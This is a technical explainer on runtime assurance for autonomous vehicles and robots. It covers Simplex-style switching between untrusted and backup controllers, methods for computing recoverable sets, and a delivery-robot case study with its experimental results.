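# Runtime assurance for autonomous systems: designing and evaluating switching logic, monitors and recoverable sets

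## What runtime assurance is and how its parts work together

Runtime assurance (RTA) is a way of building control systems that lets aircraft, spacecraft, cars and robots use a controller whose safety nobody has established in advance. A monitor checks the machine while it operates. If the next command would put the machine in a state from which it could not safely recover, the system overrides that command, often by handing control to a simpler backup that engineers trust. Otherwise, the unverified controller stays in control. A well-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, which rolls the wings level and pulls up when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) counts Auto GCAS as RTA even though the controller it overrides is a human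 pilot.

Runtime assurance requires a response as well as monitoring. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of preliminary NASA recommendations, uses the term only where the monitor triggers a response, such as a recovery maneuver, an alarm or a shutdown, and calls observation alone "runtime monitoring".

### Why a complex controller is hard to verify

Verifying a controller means showing that it meets its requirements. In commercial aviation, testing alone cannot do this. Developers must show that safety constraints hold for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log that many hours. Much of the evidence must therefore come from analysis, which is feasible for a simple controller but difficult for a large neural network. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled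 Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), formal verification of such networks scales badly and lacks a clear specification to verify against, because safety requirements concern objects, distances and rules, while a network works on pixels and learned features. A strong benchmark score is limited evidence that the whole system is safe, since the network is only one of several steps between sensor and physical action, and information can get lost between any of them. Developers would also have to repeat the whole argument each time they retrained the network.

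Learned controllers are the latest example of an old problem, which is how to keep a system safe when one part of it can't be verified. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a hospital patient who can press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify what the patient will do, but the infusion pump as a whole still has to be safe.

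### From factory upgrades to a general principle

Most RTA is based on an architecture called Simplex, which grew out of factories' reluctance to change their software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant that turned down an improvement already demonstrated on a pilot line. The technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars. Redundant computers did not solve the problem. They usually ran the same program and took the majority output, so a new version had no effect if it was installed on a minority of the machines, and if it was installed on the majority, any bug in it could bring the system down. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox.

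Simplex let redundant programs give different outputs as long as each kept the plant within stated limits, and a trusted safety controller could stand by in case a new program did not. In one demonstration, audience members rewrote the software balancing an inverted pendulum while it ran, and could insert any application-level bug. Sha and colleagues report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) then worked through the control-engineering issues in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* and applied the scheme to a deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing.

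Sha turned this into a general principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". One approach to reliable software is to have several teams write different versions of it. According to Foo's lecture slides of the same title, the article found that dividing the development effort in this way can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture, and that a simple, reliable core covering the critical functions matters most.

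Sorting a list is a simple example of runtime assurance. Suppose engineers have proved a slow bubble sort correct and also have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list but prevent it from adding, deleting or altering items. A short verified routine then checks in one pass whether the output is in order, and a timer limits the wait. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or none in time, the bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

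Engineers can check whether a steering command leaves the machine in a state that the simple controller can still handle, as Sha points out, even though they can't check the command itself for correctness the way they would check a sorted list. The Boeing 777 follows this pattern. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller is based on control laws that had served on the 747 for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay inside the envelope that the secondary one can stabilize.

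### A car, a barrier and the states between

A car approaching a barrier is enough to make the terms exact. Its distance from the barrier is d, and its speed v is 20 m/s (72 km/h). The *untrusted controller*, the one whose safety nobody has verified, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The *backup controller*, the trusted one, does nothing but brake at b = 5 m/s² until the car stands still. While the car moves,

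ḋ = −v, v̇ = u, with −5 ≤ u ≤ 2,

where the dots mark rates of change and u is the commanded acceleration. The car is the *plant*, the physical system under control, and the pair (d, v) is its *state*.

The *unsafe set* contains the states that the plant must never enter, here every state with d ≤ 0. In other applications it might include states with an empty fuel tank or a position outside a permitted area. A system can be outside the unsafe set and still be certain to enter it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which no controller can stop in time. Safety therefore depends on staying within a smaller region, the *recoverable set*. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) defines this as an invariant subset of the safe states from which the backup controller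 is sure to preserve safety. An *invariant set* is one that the system never leaves under a given controller once it is inside. For the car, the recoverable set contains every combination of distance and speed from which full braking ends short of the barrier. The set depends on the backup, so weaker brakes make it smaller. Engineers can compute the set in advance or use simulation while the vehicle runs to test whether individual states belong to it.

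Braking must end in the *terminal set*, a small invariant set. For the car, this set contains all states with v = 0 and d > 0, and it is invariant because a parked car with its brakes on stays parked. Aircraft cannot stop in the air, so their terminal set may be level flight or a circling pattern.

The *reachable set* contains every state the system could occupy within a given period, allowing for uncertainty. If the untrusted controller can choose any acceleration between −5 and 2 m/s², then after one second the car will be between 17.5 and 21 m closer to the barrier, and its speed will be between 15 and 22 m/s. The designer must work out how small d can become before the car has to brake, given that it may still be speeding up when the decision is made.

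### One control cycle

At the start of each cycle, the sensors measure d and v, and both controllers compute a command from that state. Suppose the untrusted controller outputs +2 m/s² and the backup, as always, outputs −5 m/s². The *monitor*, the component that checks whether a stated condition holds, predicts the car's state after one cycle at +2 and tests whether that state is still recoverable. The *decision logic* uses the result to choose the command sent to the plant, which is +2 if the test succeeds and −5 if it fails. The car then moves, and the cycle repeats. If the cycle runs ten times a second, a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m between decisions.

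Testing the present state is not enough, because a car just inside the recoverable set can leave it by accelerating for a single cycle, and by the next reading it would be too late to brake.

To prove that this works, suppose the car starts in the recoverable set. If the monitor accepts the untrusted command, the next state is in the set, because that is what the monitor tested. If it rejects the command, the backup acts, and the car stays in the set because the set is invariant under the backup. Either way, the car is still in the set one cycle later, and the same reasoning applies to every cycle after that. Hobbs and colleagues give this argument for any system whose next state is a known function of its present state and command. The argument assumes nothing about the untrusted controller, so it holds even if that controller issues random commands.

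The literature has no settled vocabulary for these parts, partly because researchers in different fields kept reinventing the scheme.

| Part | Other names |
|---|---|
| Untrusted controller | primary, advanced, nominal, experimental, complex or high-performance controller; complex function; generator |
| Backup controller | safety, recovery, reversionary, verified or high-assurance controller; alternative function; fallback |
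| Monitor | safety monitor, boundary monitor, runtime monitor, watchdog |
| Decision logic | decision module, switch, switching policy |
| Recoverable set | safe set, safe operational region |
| Terminal set | backup set, terminal feasible invariant set |
| The whole arrangement | Simplex, shielding, sandboxing, safety filtering, active set invariance |

Some of the names are easy to misunderstand. Hobbs and colleagues list "baseline controller" as a term for the untrusted controller, but in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) it means the verified backup. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the "safety monitor" also makes the switching decision. "Recovery" and "reversionary" controllers usually differ too. A recovery controller gets the vehicle out of danger and returns control as soon as possible, whereas a reversionary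 controller takes over the rest of the task, perhaps with poorer performance.

### What is left to prove

The short proof assumes that the model of the car is right, that the sensors report d and v accurately, and that the computer finishes on time. RTA moves the burden of proof from the untrusted controller to the monitor, the decision logic, the backup and the data they use. Brat and Pai list input assurance as a separate function because a monitor fed the wrong distance will approve the wrong commands. Sha also requires that faults in the complex part of the software not corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always get its turn on the processor in time, and that it work correctly under every fault the designers have assumed. In the car, a planning program that crashes or monopolizes the processor must not stall the braking routine.

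Hobbs and colleagues stress that verification gets no harder as the untrusted controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it after the controller is updated. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this property separation and warns that it is more fragile than the field has assumed, because its conditions had not been stated precisely and a widely used certification pattern violates them. For instance, verification can depend on the controller through the monitor's error rate. If engineers measure that rate in the situations that one controller produces, a retrained controller may steer the vehicle into situations where the monitor errs more often.

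Sources disagree about whether the untrusted controller still needs assurance of its own. Brat and Pai hold that it does, as a second layer of defense against hazardous interactions that may emerge when the parts work together. They contrast this with ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard for aircraft, which advocates RTA for functions that have not gone through the traditional development process. The two positions may differ little in practice, because under the standard, designers should not use RTA to make up for poor design, and a controller that keeps triggering the backup is not worth using.

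RTA also has drawbacks. It adds components that can fail, evidence that certifiers must examine, and openings for cyberattacks. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using RTA where a simple controller would meet the requirements, or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

### Switching and correcting

A *safety filter* is any module that passes or alters a proposed command to keep the system safe. RTA designs fall into two families according to how they intervene. A *switching design*, the Simplex kind, gives full control to either the untrusted controller or the backup, so the car in the example gets either +2 or −5. A *correcting filter* changes the command as little as it can. It might reduce +2 to +0.5, then to gentle braking as the car gets closer to the barrier. Many correcting filters use a *control barrier function* (CBF), a function of the state that is positive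 inside a safe set. The filter allows only commands that keep this function from decreasing faster than a permitted rate.

Correction is usually gentler on passengers and machinery, but it needs more computation and a suitable mathematical description of the safe set. Switching is simpler, but according to Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, it limits the untrusted controller to the region that engineers have certified for the backup. The sources disagree about what causes chatter, the rapid jumping of commands back and forth. Hobbs and colleagues attribute it to switching and regard correcting filters as the solution, while Jäger and colleagues list it as a drawback of filters. Both could be right, because the smoothness that Hobbs and colleagues describe is a property of the filter's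 mathematics, and a filter that runs on a computer in discrete steps could still produce jumpy commands.

### Too late or too often

An RTA system can fail by intervening too late. Miller and colleagues attribute this to a popular and natural-looking rule that simulates the untrusted controller for a fixed time and switches only if the simulation enters the unsafe set. With a one-second simulation and the car accelerating at 2 m/s², the rule would switch to the backup about 21 m from the barrier. It doesn't check whether the brakes can stop the car in that distance, so inertia and delays may leave the backup unable to prevent a collision by the time it takes over.

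The opposite failure is *conservatism*, which means intervening when the untrusted controller would have stayed safe. A rule that applied the brakes a kilometer before the barrier would never lead to a collision, but it would leave the untrusted controller almost nothing to do. One measure of conservatism is *utilization*, the share of operating time in which the untrusted controller stays in charge. Too many interventions can also reduce safety when people are involved. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Elevator doors can reasonably err toward intervening, since reopening for no reason delays people by a few seconds, while closing on someone does real harm.

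## Choosing a backup maneuver and computing the states it can recover

Runtime assurance can protect a system only in states from which its backup maneuver still works, so the design begins with the backup. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, set two requirements for it. The backup must keep the system in a terminal set forever once it is there. It must also bring the system into that set from the surrounding states within a fixed time, without letting it enter an unsafe state.

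The second requirement matters because many terminal sets have no thickness. The parked car's set contains only states with a speed of exactly zero, so a nudge from behind takes the car out of it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise designers to show that the backup returns the plant to the set after a small disturbance, or to find a larger invariant region around it.

### Where the maneuver should end

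A car or a hovering drone can end its backup maneuver by stopping in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft can use a circling pattern as its terminal set, but that set is invariant only while the fuel lasts, so the aircraft still needs a way to land.

A spacecraft can do better, because some safe orbits need no thrust at all. Hobbs and colleagues work out the case of a spacecraft maneuvering near a target that is itself on a circular orbit. The spacecraft must stay at least a distance R from the target and must not run out of fuel. Let x be its height above the target's orbit and y its distance ahead of the target. One terminal set is a parking position on the target's own orbit, at least R ahead or behind, with no relative motion. Another is an ellipse around the target,

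x² + y²/4 = b², with b ≥ R.

The spacecraft drifts around this ellipse with its engines off if its relative velocity is ẋ = ny/2 and ẏ = −2nx, where n is 2π divided by the orbital period. It never comes closer than b, and in this model it burns no more fuel, so it cannot later violate either constraint. The backup maneuver must put the spacecraft on such an ellipse before the fuel runs out.

Stopping can be a hazard when other things are moving. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a moving obstacle as wide as the hallway. The robot's top speed is 1.5 m/s and the obstacle travels at 3 m/s, so the obstacle will hit the robot whether it stops or drives away. The backup maneuver is therefore to drive into a recess in the wall and wait there. A maneuver can also be safe in one phase of operation and dangerous in another, which is why the F-16's automatic pull-up must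 not trigger during landing or aerial refueling.

Among maneuvers that end somewhere safe, a stronger one can recover more states. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns learned control of mobile phone networks, requires the backup to have more control authority than the untrusted controller, on the grounds that it could not otherwise undo that controller's actions. This is too strict as a general rule. In the braking example, the untrusted controller may brake as hard as the backup, but the backup is still adequate because the monitor tests each command before the car carries it out. The backup only needs enough authority to recover from the states the monitor lets the car enter.

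It also helps if engineers can predict the maneuver well. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, note that fast robots perform best in conditions where models are least accurate, such as when tires are sliding. Their guarantee requires an accurate model of the backup but not of the untrusted controller. This reduces the modeling work, but the backup takes over in whatever state the untrusted controller has left the vehicle. If the car is already sliding, the model of the backup has to cover slides too.

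Backup maneuvers used in practice tend to be simple. *OcclusionCBF* (2026), for example, mentions a lane-keeping controller with limited steering and one that drives toward a designated recovery area.

### The recoverable set, formally

Miller and colleagues turn the definition of a recoverable set R into two conditions. If B is the unsafe set and D(q, S) is the state that the plant reaches from q after one step under the backup S, then

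R ∩ B = ∅, and D(q, S) ∈ R for every q in R.

R contains no unsafe state, and the backup never takes the system out of R. If two sets meet both conditions, so does their union, because the backup keeps the system in whichever set it started in. The union of all such sets is therefore the unique largest one. Engineers rarely find it exactly, but any recoverable set that contains the starting state is enough for safety. A smaller set only makes the system intervene earlier.

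The *viability kernel* contains every state from which some permitted control could keep the plant safe forever, so it does not depend on the choice of backup. No backup can recover a state outside the kernel, and a mediocre backup recovers much less than the whole kernel.

### The braking example and its weak point

A car that brakes at b from speed v needs v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b), and the recoverable set is

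R = {(d, v) : d > v²/(2b)}.

At 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s², the car must be more than 40 m from the barrier.

To check this against the definition, let m = d − v²/(2b), the gap left in front of the car after it stops. While the car brakes, d and v²/(2b) both fall at rate v, so m does not change. A positive m therefore stays positive, and R is closed under braking. A positive m also means a positive d, so R contains no unsafe state. Since nothing stops this car faster than full braking, R is also the viability kernel.

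Suppose the road is wet and allows braking at only 3 m/s². The true stopping distance from 20 m/s is then 400/6 = 66.7 m. The proof is correct for a car that can brake at 5 m/s², but a monitor that still assumes this rate may leave the untrusted controller in charge until the car is just over 40 m from the barrier. The car will then hit the barrier at nearly 13 m/s (46 km/h).

Designing for 3 m/s² removes the danger, but on a dry road the system will brake 26.7 m earlier than it has to. Much of the conservatism in runtime assurance comes from such choices, and the rest comes from how engineers compute the set.

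### Exact formulas

The stopping formula is the best case. It takes almost no time to evaluate, and it adds no conservatism of its own. Hobbs and colleagues give a second formula for a vehicle that, like an aircraft, cannot stop. It moves at a constant speed of 1, and its backup is a steady turn of radius 1, always in the same direction. Let x be the distance from a wall and θ the heading, with θ = 0 pointing directly away from the wall. The backup keeps the vehicle clear of the wall exactly when

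x − sin θ − 1 ≥ 0.

A vehicle heading straight at the wall needs one turning radius of clearance. A vehicle traveling parallel to the wall needs two radii if the turn begins toward the wall and none if it begins away from it. A second backup that turned the other way would therefore make many more states recoverable, but it would require computing a second set.

Few systems have a formula like this. Miller and colleagues tested five scenarios, from cruise control to a fleet of aircraft, and derived an analytical recoverable set only for cruise control. In the other four, the baseline lookahead methods checked for entry into the unsafe set instead, which does not guarantee safety. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* describes confusing the boundaries of these two sets as a common error in applied work.

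### Ellipses from Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* is an energy-like quantity V(x) that is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and decreasing while the backup is in control. If the plant starts where V ≤ c, it can never reach a state where V is larger than c. For a linear system ẋ = Ax, where A describes the plant with the backup in control, engineers choose a positive definite matrix Q (one for which xᵀQx is positive for every nonzero x) and solve

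AᵀP + PA = −Q

for the matrix P. The Lyapunov function is then V(x) = xᵀPx, and the set {x : xᵀPx ≤ c} is an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two state variables. Any such ellipse that fits among the permitted states is a recoverable set, so engineers make c as large as the fit allows.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a damped spring whose position p and velocity w must each stay between −1 and 1. Under the backup, ṗ = w and ẇ = −p − w. The function V = 1.2p² + 0.2pw + 1.1w² falls at the rate 0.2p² + 2w², and the ellipse V ≤ 1 fits inside the square of permitted states, covering about 69% of it. Some states outside the ellipse are also recoverable. For instance, V = 1.70 at p = 0.9, w = −0.9, but the backup would still bring the spring to rest without leaving the square.

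The monitor needs very little computation at run time because it only multiplies a few numbers. The estimate is conservative because it uses a simple symmetric shape to approximate a set that may be lopsided or dented. Jäger and colleagues point out that it becomes more conservative if the plant operates under varying conditions and a single function must decrease under all of them. For nonlinear systems with polynomial equations, engineers can use sum-of-squares optimization to search for a more flexible V. This method looks for functions that are certain to be nonnegative because they are sums of squares. Hobbs and colleagues rate the computation it requires as moderate to high.

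*Contraction analysis* carries the same idea over to a moving reference, such as a planned escape route. Let J(x) be the matrix of partial derivatives of the dynamics at state x, with the backup in control. If

J(x)ᵀP + PJ(x) ≤ −2γP

in the matrix sense at every state of a region, then neighboring trajectories there approach each other at rate γ. Berrueta and colleagues use a more general version, in which P may vary with state and time, to surround a backup trajectory with a tube of radius r. At the edge of the tube, the backup reduces the distance to the reference at a rate of at least γr. If wind and modeling errors increase that distance at a rate of no more than γr, the vehicle cannot leave the tube. Engineers can therefore say how wrong the model may be before the guarantee fails, which the plain stopping formula does not tell them.

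They tested this on a simulated quadrotor passing an obstacle of uncertain size. The tubes allowed the aircraft to be at most 8 cm out of position, and γ was 0.14 per second. A computer check over 351,654 small cells confirmed the required conditions for all twenty tubes. In seven of the twenty flights, the quadrotor reached the edge of its tube before the planned switch, and the backup recovered it each time. But the gusts in these tests exceeded the theorem's limit, so the theorem does not account for the recoveries.

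### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Instead of choosing a shape in advance, engineers can compute the set point by point. Let ℓ(x) be a margin that is positive outside the unsafe set and zero or negative inside it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes

V(x) = sup_u inf_t ℓ(x(t)),

which is the smallest margin the plant will ever have if it starts at x and the controls u are the best possible. States with a positive V can avoid the unsafe set over the period considered. For the car, ℓ is the distance d, the best control is full braking, and V(d, v) = d − v²/(2b), the leftover gap m from before.

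This V is calculated for the best possible controller, so over a long enough period the method gives the viability kernel. If the actual backup is weaker, it cannot recover some states with a positive V. Engineers must then either use the optimal controller as the backup or repeat the calculation with the backup's commands in place of the optimal ones.

The method introduces no conservatism in theory, but it requires solving a partial differential equation, usually on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, the car needs 10,000 points, a four-variable model would need 100 million, and an eight-variable model would need 10¹⁶. Kim and colleagues computed a viability kernel as a reference for a four-variable model.

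Researchers have tried to get around this by training neural networks to approximate V. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, did so for an eight-variable model of a car racing around an oval track. They built on DeepReach, which trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states. Ordinary sampling seldom picks the states that matter most, those on the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable. Dallas and colleagues therefore used Pontryagin's maximum principle, a classical result from optimal control, to generate trajectories that only just stay on the track, and took 60% of the training samples from around them.

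With limited training, this cut the failure rate from 66% to 30% for a two-layer network, but only from 50% to 45% for a three-layer network. Longer training reduced it to about 8%. At a longer prediction horizon of six seconds, the failure rate was still 36%, compared with 47% for ordinary sampling.

The main worry is that the network trained with ordinary sampling produced a set that was too large, so it labeled unrecoverable states as safe. An ellipse that is too small only reduces utilization. The researchers could not compute the exact set for this car, so they compared the learned shapes with those from a bigger network with more training, which may also have errors. In a test on a real car, the learned function took around 3 ms per decision and kept a human driver on the track by slowing the car from 13.5 to 9.7 m/s before the turns. The test is good evidence that the approach is useful,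 but a network with these failure rates cannot by itself be the trusted part of the design.

### Propagating whole sets of states

Engineers can also check many starting states at once. They take a small cell of states and compute a tube guaranteed to contain every trajectory that starts in the cell and follows the backup maneuver. If the tube avoids the unsafe set and ends inside the terminal set, every state in the cell is recoverable. Otherwise, they split the cell and repeat the check on each piece.

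For the car on a wet road, take the cell of speeds from 19 to 21 m/s and distances from 70 to 72 m. The worst case is a car at 21 m/s and 70 m, which would need 73.5 m to stop, so the cell fails. If we split the cell by speed, the half from 19 to 20 m/s passes because a car in it needs at most 66.7 m to stop. The other half needs further splitting.

The main source of conservatism here is the *wrapping effect*. A computer has to store the tube as a simple shape, such as a box, which rarely matches the true set of states. Suppose the dynamics rotate a square of states by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has sides 1.41 times as long. The next step rotates this whole box, including its empty corners, and needs a larger box still. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. A tube this inflated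 can touch the unsafe set even when no real trajectory does.

Smaller cells reduce the effect, and so do shapes that fit the set more closely. A *Taylor model* describes the set with a polynomial, which can follow its curves, plus a small interval that covers the remaining error. Errors still build up over long periods, and the calculation requires so much computation that engineers commonly do it before deployment rather than on the vehicle.

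### Simulating the backup from the present state

The monitor may not need a description of the whole set at all, because it only has to know whether one particular state is in it. Suppose C contains the states that are not unsafe, S₀ is the terminal set, and φ(τ; x) is the state that the backup reaches from x after τ seconds. Kim and colleagues define the *implicit safe set* for a horizon T as

{x ∈ C : φ(τ; x) ∈ C for all τ from 0 to T, and φ(T; x) ∈ S₀}.

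To test a state, the computer simulates the backup from there and checks that the trajectory stays safe and ends in the terminal set. For the spring, one second of simulation shows that the backup brings the state p = 0.9, w = −0.9 into the ellipse without leaving the square, so the state passes after all.

The implicit set is closed under the backup. If a maneuver passes, every state the backup reaches along it also passes, because the rest of the maneuver still ends in the terminal set, where the backup can hold the plant for as long as necessary.

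A longer horizon T makes the test less conservative. At T = 0, only states already in the terminal set pass. For a car that brakes at 5 m/s², a three-second simulation rejects any speed above 15 m/s, even if the barrier is a kilometer away, because the car is still moving when the simulation ends. A car traveling at 20 m/s needs a horizon of at least four seconds to pass.

Simulation works well with many state variables and changing surroundings, because engineers can update the model without recomputing a set. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the maneuver gets longer. A simulation also checks only a finite number of instants. With a step of 0.1 s, a car at 20 m/s moves 2 m between checks, so the simulation could miss a collision with a post. Smaller steps or a margin around every obstacle solve this.

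A larger terminal set allows a shorter simulation, so work done in advance can save work on the vehicle. Several papers from 2026 exploit this:

- *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) uses sum-of-squares optimization to work backward from a small terminal set to a larger one, and extends the backup so that it holds the larger set.
- *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) lets one controller bring the plant to the terminal set and a different one hold it there. A controller that is good at covering distance need not be good at staying put.
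- *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) enlarges the set during operation with the help of stored pieces of backup trajectories.

### A delivery robot with two backups

In October 2026, Jäger and colleagues published a design that combines several of these methods. It is intended to allow the most demanding calculations to be done in advance without relying on one small set for all conditions. They tested it on a delivery robot with two driven wheels that must stay within 1 m of a planned path along a sidewalk. The state is the robot's sideways distance from the path and its heading error. The path's curvature is a parameter that varies along the path.

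Each backup is a version of pure pursuit, a standard rule that steers the robot along an arc toward a point further along the path. In the usual version, the distance to that point depends on the robot's speed, and the speed depends on the arc. The researchers removed this loop because it would have worsened the wrapping effect. They therefore chose the backup's control law partly because it was easier to analyze.

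The researchers first looked for an ellipse around the path in which contraction holds at every curvature. They divided the range of curvatures into bins, generated ten candidate matrices P from the Lyapunov equation, and searched for the largest ellipse in which they could verify contraction for all bins. This ellipse then served as the target for Taylor-model propagation. For each bin, the program started with the whole state space as a single cell and followed the backup maneuver for 3.5 seconds. It accepted a cell if all predicted states stayed within 1 m of the path and ended inside the ellipse. It split cells that failed, up to ten levels deep. The accepted cells cover a considerably larger region than the ellipse.

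While the robot drives, the decision logic estimates which curvature bins lie ahead and keeps only the states that are recoverable in all of them. This gives a larger region than a set that must work for every curvature in the design range. But it also makes safety depend on the curvature estimate, which comes from fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. The fit can miss a sharp bend if it uses many points, and noise causes false alarms if it uses few.

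The argument also seems to have a gap. If a state is in the regions for both gentle and sharp curves, the backup can recover from it on a path that is gentle throughout or sharp throughout. Recovery is not guaranteed if the path turns sharp halfway through, because by then the robot may have left the region for sharp curves. Jäger and colleagues hold that their trajectory-based proofs cover such changes, but they do not show this step in detail. Their simulations included paths with changing curvature, and none violated the 1 m limit.

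They analyzed 24 versions of the backup, which took about 100 minutes each on a laptop, and kept two. The slower one drives at 1.0 m/s and has a recoverable set of 752 accepted cells, compared with 664 for the faster one, which drives at 1.5 m/s. The untrusted controller may act as long as at least one backup can recover from the predicted next state. When neither can, the last backup that passed this test takes over. During the recovery, the robot may switch to the faster backup as soon as the predicted state is in that backup's recoverable set.

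#### Simulations

The first tests used the same equations as the proofs. In each of 1,000 runs per design, the researchers reversed the untrusted controller's steering for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path. They also recorded how far the robot was from the path when the backup took over, to see how much freedom each design leaves the untrusted controller.

| Design | Mean distance at takeover | Largest distance at takeover | Mean recovery time |
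|---|---|---|---|
| Slow backup only | 0.406 m | 0.601 m | 2.82 s |
| Fast backup only | 0.392 m | 0.656 m | 2.34 s |
| Both backups | 0.439 m | 0.706 m | 2.46 s |

Using both backups increased the mean distance by 8% over the better single one, a modest gain given that a second backup has to be certified. The "untrusted" controller in these runs was one of the backups with a fault added, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a learned controller would gain.

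In a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and noisy sensors, the designs that had been safe when the monitor predicted one control step ahead (0.05 s) let the robot drift up to 3.3 m from the path. Predicting further ahead makes the backup take over earlier, and with a ten-step prediction the robot stayed within the limit.

#### Experiments on the robot

The physical robot showed the same pattern when driven around circles of three different curvatures, with five to ten faults injected for each setting.

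| Prediction | Slow backup: largest deviation (violations) | Fast backup: largest deviation (violations) | Both: largest deviation (violations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m (10) | 9.46 m (9) | 10.82 m (8) |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m (13) | 2.31 m (14) | 1.96 m (9) |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m (0) | 0.94 m (0) | 1.11 m (3) |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m (0) | 0.68 m (0) | 0.58 m (0) |

Having both backups available gives the untrusted controller more room, but on real hardware at half a second, it led to safety violations that did not occur with either backup alone. Jäger and colleagues traced the violations to moments when the robot switched to the fast backup in the middle of a recovery.

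They then let a neural network, trained to imitate a human operator, drive the robot along an urban test track, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 s. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path. Excluding interventions at the start and end of the track, which the researchers attribute to breaks in the planned path, the backups took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 s. Three runs are few, but they show that the design can let a learned controller drive most of the time.

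Over 81,749 control cycles, the decision logic took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most, out of the 50 ms available. The maximum is the longest observed time, not a proven upper bound, and the researchers say the large gap between it and the average still needs explaining.

The most important limit is that the certified sets assume the robot turns and changes speed exactly as commanded, with no slip, delay or limit on acceleration. The longer prediction compensates for this, but the researchers chose its length by trial and have not proved how long it needs to be. They propose including slip, delay and acceleration limits in the offline calculation instead. That would add state variables to a model that now has only two, and they have not yet tested the method with more.

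## Setting the rule for taking control away and giving it back

Once engineers know which states the backup can recover from, they still have to decide when it should take over. Keeping the untrusted controller in charge for as long as its predicted path is safe does not guarantee safety, though designers have used this rule widely, including for aircraft collision avoidance.

### Why a safe predicted path is not enough

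Miller and colleagues show the flaw with a system that has three states: start, trap and crash. Only crash is unsafe. From start, the backup controller keeps the system there, while the untrusted controller moves it to trap. From trap, both controllers move it to crash.

Suppose the switching rule checks only whether the next predicted state is unsafe. From the state "start", the untrusted controller would move the system to "trap", which is not itself unsafe, so the rule leaves that controller in charge. Once the system is in "trap", the rule predicts a crash and switches to the backup controller, but the backup also crashes from that state.

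Looking two steps ahead would solve the problem for this system, but not if we put a second trap between the first one and the crash. A rule that looks any fixed number of steps ahead will fail if the chain of traps is long enough, because it checks where the untrusted controller is taking the system without checking whether the backup can still get it out.

In the braking example, a one-second lookahead would let the car hit the barrier at nearly 14 m/s (50 km/h). A lookahead of 1.83 seconds would be just long enough at 20 m/s, because the accelerating car covers its 40 m stopping distance in that time. At 30 m/s, the same lookahead would apply the brakes 58 m from the barrier, when the car needs 90 m to stop. A designer could choose a lookahead long enough for the car's top speed, but a ten-second lookahead would make a car at 20 m/s brake 300 m before the barrier. A longer lookahead also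 depends more on predicting the untrusted controller, the part of the system engineers understand least.

The horizon's effect is less regular in experiments. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tests horizons of one to eight steps for a monitor that checks whether a car can still complete its mission. With horizons of one and two steps, the monitor reacted too late. In runs without faults, the false-rejection rate rose from 1% at one step to 11% at six, then fell to 2% at eight, where every mission succeeded. The paper nevertheless recommends four steps. All the success rates are multiples of one-sixth, so there may have been only six runs per horizon, which would be too few to choose between the horizons.

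Miller and colleagues also report that lookahead rules violated safety in two of three variants of a cruise-control simulation, which they attribute to the flaw described above. But they say the cruise-control tests checked against the recoverable set, which should have prevented violations if the vehicle started inside it. The altered starting conditions may have put the vehicle outside. The three-state example is therefore better evidence against the rule than these simulations.

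### Switching at the edge of the recoverable set

As in the basic control cycle, the untrusted controller U stays in charge only if the next state it would produce, D(q, U), is in a recoverable set R that contains the starting state. Otherwise, the backup S acts.

Miller and colleagues argue for safety by induction over the states q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on. The starting state q₀ is in R by assumption. If qᵢ is in R, then so is qᵢ₊₁, because U acts only when the rule has just checked that the next state is in R, and the backup S keeps the system in R.

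The same proof fails for the obvious rule, which uses "all states that are not unsafe" in place of R. The step for U still works, but the step for S does not, because a backup that starts in a safe state may end up in an unsafe one, as it does from trap. In the three-state system, R contains only start, so the new rule never lets the untrusted controller move to trap.

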